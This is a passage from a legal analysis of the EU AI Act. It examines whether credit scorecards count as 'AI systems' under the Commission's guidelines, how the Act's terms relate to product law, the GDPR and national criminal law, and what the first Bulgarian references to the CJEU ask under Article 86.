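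Paragraph 42 is the hardest to defend. The Commission writes there that certain models "have the capacity to infer" but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". Under recital 12, however, the capacity to infer takes an AI system beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so a model that has this capacity in the recital's sense must go beyond basic data processing. Paragraph 46 makes the Commission's position even harder to defend, because it defines basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. A regression model whose weights come from data does not fit that definition.

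Long use is also a poor test. Article 3(1) doesn't mention it, and it would mean that a technique could stop being AI just because people kept using it. The Commission doesn't apply the test consistently, since paragraph 39 counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, calls it "hardly a principled basis" for the definition. The Act already has a transitional rule for older products in Article 111(2), which the Commission cites in a footnote to the same paragraph.

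The performance test in paragraph 49 excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Villalobos-Quesada objects that the Commission sets no threshold. Taken literally, the test would also exclude a neural network so badly trained that it predicts no better than an average. If a hospital used that network, the network's poor performance would be a reason for more supervision. The test is also not needed to exclude the temperature program. Its programmers fixed the whole calculation, so it falls outside the definition for the same reason as a tax calculator.

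The Commission's treatment of the chess program is also inconsistent. The program uses minimax, a search method, and paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that enable inference. The Commission excludes the program because it does not learn from data, but expert systems don't learn from data either. Wendehorst's second factor, searching for a goal while in use, would favour including the program.

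Linklaters finds the exclusion of optimisation systems odd because many AI tools simply solve optimisation problems. It makes a similar complaint about the Commission's weather example, in which machine learning approximates cloud processes to speed up a physics-based forecast. That exclusion seems to depend on the technology's purpose rather than its nature. One can defend it on the ground that the learned component only assists a physical model. The exclusion of the satellite network is harder to explain, because the network learns to predict traffic and uses the predictions to allocate resources, and Article 3(1) lists both predictions and decisions as outputs.

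Linklaters doubts that any of this matters much in practice, since the uses that the Act regulates heavily will often need technology that is clearly AI. But this also weakens the case for the exclusions. They make little difference in harmless fields, where most AI systems face no requirements anyway. But they remove protection from the people affected in sensitive fields such as credit scoring, where lenders still widely use simple statistical methods.

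### Is a credit scorecard an AI system?

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as income and past late payments, and the total indicates how likely the applicant is to repay. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, built two scorecards to test the definition. They first distinguished levels of inference according to how far data shape the way a system turns inputs into outputs:

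| Level | What data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fix every step | Hand-written rules, simple averages |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Ordinary logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several predefined structures to use | Regression with automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure itself | Decision trees (3a), nearest-neighbour methods (3b) |
| 4 | The features that represent the input | Deep neural networks |

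The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it does not help with expert systems. Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that Level 0 is outside the definition and that Levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer. They leave Levels 1 and 2 open.

Both scorecards used the same data on 150,000 borrowers and predicted whether someone would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. The first step was to divide each variable into ranges, or bins, and give each bin a "weight of evidence":

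WoE = ln(share of all non-defaulters in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin)

In one trial division, for example, the lowest income bin contained about 13.1% of the non-defaulters and 17.6% of the defaulters. Its weight of evidence was therefore ln(0.131/0.176), or about −0.30, where the minus sign indicates higher risk. The next steps were to select the variables, fit a logistic regression to these values and convert the result into points, with every 20 points doubling the odds of repayment.

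For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm set the bin boundaries, and a program added variables one at a time as long as each improved the predictions enough. For the manual scorecard, people set the boundaries and selected the variables with the help of statistical tables. Poretschkin and Naeven classify a whole system by its highest-level step, so the semi-automated scorecard is at Level 3a and the manual one at Level 1.

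Whether the manual scorecard counts as an AI system depends on a badly written sentence in paragraph 42. There the Commission excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

On a broad reading, this paragraph of the guidelines excludes systems based on regression models. Level 1 is then too low for a system to count as an AI system, so the manual scorecard is outside the Act. The semi-automated scorecard is still an AI system, because data determined its structure as well as its numbers. Poretschkin and Naeven consider this reading possible but find the paragraph confusing, since regression models generally have nothing to do with speeding up optimisation.

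On a narrow reading, the sentence excludes only tools that speed up or approximate the calculation of a regression. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant this. Paragraph 42 would then exclude neither scorecard. Fitting the weights can count as deriving a model from data, so Level 1 can be enough and both scorecards can be AI systems.

The broad reading separates two scorecards in law even though they treat applicants almost identically. Someone with two or more payments that were 30 to 59 days late loses 28 points on the semi-automated scorecard and 29 on the manual one. The semi-automated scorecard ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter about 85.2% of the time, and the manual one about 85.0%. Poretschkin and Naeven add that a scorecard would stay at Level 3a if staff merged two similar bins by hand, but not if they replaced all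 the computer's boundaries with their own. On the broad reading, a lender that replaced those boundaries and also had staff choose the variables could take its scorecard outside the Act with little change for its customers.

If logistic regression counts as a "basic statistical learning rule", the performance test in paragraph 49 might exclude even the semi-automated scorecard, since the manual one performs almost as well. That would conflict with the broad reading of paragraph 42, which leaves the semi-automated scorecard inside the definition.

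Annex III, which lists uses that can make an AI system high-risk under Article 6, includes credit scoring. This favours the narrow reading, because excluding regression would leave many ordinary scorecards outside rules written for credit scoring. It isn't conclusive, because the annex covers only systems that already meet Article 3(1), and the entry would still apply to lenders that use decision trees or neural networks. The drafting history gives the narrow reading a little more support. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, a Council draft listed logistic regression as a machine-learning technique, and during the Commission's later consultation on the Guidelines, industry representatives questioned whether it was AI.

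The narrow reading is better, mainly because it avoids most of the conflict with recital 12. A lender with a manual scorecard could still cite paragraph 42 in court, and the judges would have to consider it if Grimaldi applies. But the lender would be relying on a non-binding sentence of disputed meaning, and the court would have to decide the case under Article 3(1).

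## Which other terms in the AI Act have an EU meaning, and which depend on national law?

Suppose that a lender's scorecard is an AI system. Who is responsible for it, whether it is high-risk and whether a rejected applicant can demand an explanation then depend on other terms in the Act. The meanings of these terms come from several places:

| Where the meaning comes from | Examples |
|---|---|
| The Act's own definitions, mostly modelled on EU product law | "provider", "deployer", "placing on the market", "putting into service" |
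| Another EU act to which the definition refers | "personal data", "profiling" |
| The Act's own definition, which differs from that of another EU act | "biometric data" |
| Partly national law | The minimum sentence condition in Article 5(1)(h)(iii) |
| No definition and no reference | "decision" in Article 86 |

Member States have a say only where the Act refers to their law, and even there they control only part of the rule.

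### Terms borrowed from product law

The AI Act takes much of its vocabulary from long-standing EU rules on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under Regulation 765/2008, a general EU law on product controls, placing a product on the market means making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 3(9) and (10) of the AI Act repeat these definitions almost word for word for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Courts therefore have good reason to apply what product law has already settled, for instance that a business can place something on the market by giving it away.

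"Provider" in the AI Act resembles "manufacturer" in Regulation 765/2008, which includes a company that has a product made by someone else and markets it under its own name. Similarly, a lender that orders a scorecard from a software firm and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if its staff wrote no code. The lender is also a deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. "Deployer" has no close equivalent in Regulation 765/2008, which deals with those who make, import and sell products, so there is less case law to draw on.

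Other readings are harder to apply to the AI Act. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, treats each individual item, rather than each type of product, as placed on the market separately. That works for lifts, but thousands of customers can use the same copy of an AI system through a website. The date of placing on the market matters because Article 111(2) largely exempts older high-risk systems from the Act until their design changes significantly. Copies of a system share a design, so it makes more sense under that provision to look at the system as a whole.

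The meaning of "putting into service" varies even within product law. In the 2006 machinery directive it means the first use of a machine, while in the medical devices regulation it is the stage at which the final user first has a device that is ready for use. In the AI Act it means supplying a system for first use directly to the deployer, or for the provider's own use. If a hospital receives a diagnostic system in March and first uses it in June, the system is put into service in June under the machinery definition, but in March under the AI Act's. A ruling on the term in machinery law would therefore be a poor guide to its meaning in the AI Act.

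### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It did not change Article 3(1), so the arguments about "infers" are unaffected. Its main change to Article 3 concerns "safety component". An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product.

The AI Act has always treated a component as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The machinery directive is narrower because it requires both, and also requires that the component is sold separately and that the machine can work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The 2026 amending regulation kept the AI Act's two conditions as alternatives but added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. According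 to its recital 7, the provider determines that purpose.

The provider of software that adjusts a lift's speed to shorten waiting times can say that the software's purpose is performance. Under a new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation are not safety components. But under Article 6(1b), the software is still a safety component if its failure would endanger passengers. The provider's description therefore matters for the part of the definition based on purpose, but not for the part based on the effects of failure.

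The European Parliament and Council also added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and of slightly larger "small mid-caps". Both definitions refer to Commission recommendations, so the definitions in those recommendations now apply as part of a binding regulation.

According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments also delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and by 12 months for products under Annex I. The obligations therefore start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The law firm Steptoe notes that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

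### Must a word mean the same in the AI Act and the GDPR?

The AI Act defines "personal data" and "profiling" by reference to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so CJEU rulings on those definitions also apply to the AI Act.

Article 6(3) lets the provider of a system with an Annex III use argue that the system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. Under the GDPR, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation. A credit scorecard does this, so the lender cannot use the exemption, whatever the process is called in its national banking law.

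"Biometric data" is more difficult because the GDPR and the AI Act define it differently. Both definitions cover personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person, but Article 3(34) of the AI Act does not.

An online shop might guess a customer's mood from the rhythm of her typing. The data are personal because she has logged in, but the rhythm may not be distinctive enough to identify her. If it isn't, it is not biometric data under the GDPR. It can still be biometric data under the AI Act, whose definition does not require that the data allow identification. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and Article 50(3) requires the shop to tell customers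 if it uses such a system.

The best argument for a single meaning is recital 14, which says that the AI Act's notion of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. Companies often have to comply with both laws, and two meanings of one term make that harder. But the legislature wrote a separate definition of biometric data, whereas it defined personal data and profiling by reference to the GDPR. The final text also dropped the words about unique identification that were in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Recital 14 itself says that biometric data can allow the recognition of emotions, which does not require identifying anybody.

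The doctrine of autonomous concepts also does not require a word to have the same meaning in all EU legislation. In Martínez Sala (C-85/96, 1998), the CJEU said that EU law had no single definition of "worker" and that the meaning varied with the area of law. The broader meaning is therefore more convincing for the AI Act, although the GDPR's narrower meaning still determines which data receive its special protection.

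### When the maximum sentence decides

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the police from using live facial recognition or similar real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The one in point (iii) is for finding or identifying a criminal suspect. The offence must be listed in Annex II and punishable "in the Member State concerned" by a maximum sentence of at least four years.

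Annex II lists "kidnapping, illegal restraint or hostage-taking". Under section 239 of the German Criminal Code, the basic offence of unlawfully depriving someone of their liberty carries up to five years in prison. Under section 99 of the Austrian code it carries up to three, although the maximum is higher in serious cases, such as detention for more than a month. If someone locks a neighbour in a cellar for a day, the offence can meet the four-year condition in Germany but would normally fail it in Austria. The Austrian parliament could change that by raising the maximum sentence, without any amendment to the AI Act.

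Even in Germany, the police could not rely on the exception alone. Article 5(5) leaves each Member State to decide whether to authorise such searches, and to set detailed rules if it does. Member States can also adopt stricter rules than the Act. The legislature thus chose to allow the kind of unequal treatment that the Linster rule normally prevents.

It is less clear whether EU or national law defines "illegal restraint". Annex II is based on the EU's 2002 law on the European arrest warrant, which lists offences "as they are defined by the law of the issuing Member State". The AI Act refers to national law for the sentence but does not repeat those words, so one could argue that the offences in Annex II are autonomous concepts. But a national sentence has to attach to a national offence, and EU law has no complete definition of murder or robbery that a court could use instead. The most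 workable reading is probably that national law defines the offence and EU law sets the outer limits of the category, so that a Member State could not label shoplifting "armed robbery" to make facial recognition available.

The 2026 amendments added another reference to national law. Two new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One of them, in Article 5(1)(bb), concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. An EU directive defines the material, but the prohibition does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. The recitals give the examples of police investigations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The same test could therefore be lawful in a country whose law protects such testers and prohibited in one whose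 law does not.

The other new prohibition covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. It describes valid consent in detail, largely in the GDPR's vocabulary, and does not refer to national law, so a Member State cannot treat silence as consent.

### Is a credit score a "decision"?

Article 86(1) gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions from the deployer of an AI system. According to the Covington law firm's blog Inside Global Tech, the decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system and must have legal effects on the person or affect them similarly significantly. The Act does not define "decision" or refer to national law for its meaning, so the word needs an EU meaning.

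The CJEU has already interpreted "decision" in the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank refused the loan. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. As EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* recounts, the CJEU held that calculating the probability was itself automated decision-making if the bank "draws strongly" on the result. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the agency would have had no duty to explain its score and the bank might not have known how the agency calculated it.

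There is a good argument for reading Article 86 the same way, because the two provisions describe the effects of a decision in almost the same words and a similar gap could arise. A credit agency that runs a scoring system is its deployer, but a bank that only buys the score may not be. Article 86 covers only decisions "taken by the deployer", so it would then not cover the bank's refusal of a loan. If the score is itself a decision, the applicant can at least demand an explanation from the agency.

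The wording of Article 86 suggests a narrower reading of "decision". It refers to a decision taken "on the basis of the output", which treats the output and the decision as separate. The GDPR provision does not make that distinction. A broad reading is also less necessary, because Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. If the bank runs the scoring system itself, an applicant has the right to an explanation even when an employee makes the final choice.

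Extending SCHUFA to Article 86 would also achieve little in credit cases. Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. If a bank draws strongly on an agency's score, SCHUFA already makes the score a decision under the GDPR, and the applicant can ask the agency how it reached the result. If the bank gives the score only modest weight, the SCHUFA test is not met. The narrower reading of Article 86 therefore seems better, although it leaves some applicants without an explanation when a bank uses a purchased score as one factor among several.

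The CJEU may soon say more about the GDPR concept of automated decision-making. An Austrian consumer association sued an online shop that automatically refuses to let some customers pay by instalments because of their credit rating. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), a court has asked in C-568/25 whether this falls under the concept. The answer could help settle how serious the effect on a person must be, a condition that also appears in Article 86 of the AI Act.

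### Telephone bills in Sofia

The Sofia District Court made the first request for a preliminary ruling on the AI Act on 25 November 2024 (Parsa 2025, *L’intelligence artificielle et protection du consommateur, quand l’addition ne passe pas*). In that case, C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that Article 86 applies to Yettel's automatic calculation of charges.

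The CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, seven of which cite the AI Act. The Bulgarian court asks whether a consumer has the right to know which algorithm produced an invoice and what data went into it, whether a court can demand the source code, and whether a judge must be able to review the result. Most of the other questions concern consumer law, such as whether Yettel can calculate compensation for early termination from its standard fee when the customer had agreed to a lower promotional one.

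Article 86 applies only if the billing program is an AI system and is high-risk, and none of the questions covers either point. The questions also refer to "automated decisions" within the meaning of Article 86, a phrase the article does not use. A program that multiplies minutes by a tariff resembles the tax calculator, which is outside Article 3(1), and Annex III does not list telephone billing. The CJEU could therefore reject the Article 86 argument without deciding what "decision" means.

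If the CJEU does reach the question about source code, its earlier GDPR judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025) is likely to matter. The court held there that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not such an explanation. Source code would be even less use to most telephone customers, though an expert could use it to check whether Yettel's explanation is true.

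The same court sent a second request in a case between Yettel and a defendant also named FB. The CJEU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the judges rejected it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025, because it did not adequately explain why the answers were needed or how EU law related to the national rules. That does not decide the first case, but a request that asks 17 questions without explaining why billing software is high-risk could meet the same objection.

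### An expert's software and a question of timing

The Sofia court's other AI Act case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), an expert produced a report with software that simulates a road accident from data he enters. The software was not intended for the EU market, but the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its results against his own knowledge. The court asks ten questions, including whether the program is a high-risk AI system, how much the expert must explain, and whether his checks amount to sufficient human oversight.

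One entry in Annex III covers AI systems that help a judicial authority to establish the facts, interpret the law and apply it to the case. Such a system must be "intended to be used" by the authority or "on their behalf". According to EU Law Radar, a literal reading excludes the expert's software, because an expert is not a judicial authority. It suggests borrowing the SCHUFA test and asking whether the judge draws strongly on the software's output, since a biased result can do the same harm whoever runs the program.

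A court-appointed expert might well act "on their behalf", which weakens the literal argument. The words "intended to be used" are a bigger obstacle, because they refer to the provider's purpose for the system, and a program made for accident analysis in general may never have had a judicial purpose. SCHUFA does not remove that obstacle, because it concerns the word "decision", which does not appear in this entry in Annex III. However, under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose can become its provider if the change makes the system high-risk. The expert might therefore be responsible for the software himself, depending on how he adapted it.

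Neither case had produced a ruling by May 2026. That month, Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet". EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending. Timing is one difficulty, because both requests reached the CJEU before Article 86 applied. In C-245/25, the Sofia court asks whether it can request an interpretation of provisions that are in force but not yet applicable, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier and still have effects.

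Article 267 does not stop a court from referring a question about a provision that does not yet apply, but the CJEU does not answer hypothetical questions, so the interpretation has to matter to the case. The CJEU usually applies new rules to the future effects of an existing situation but not to events that are already complete. An invoice from 2024 is probably a completed event. A court's reliance on an expert's report after the relevant provisions begin to apply is not, even if the expert wrote the report earlier.

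The 2026 amendments delayed the main obligations for Annex III systems by sixteen months, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. A bank customer could argue that the right applies from that date, because Annex III already lists credit scoring. The bank could reply that no system is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules in Article 6 apply. The customer's reading gives Article 86 some practical effect in the meantime, but the bank's fits better with the decision to give companies more time.
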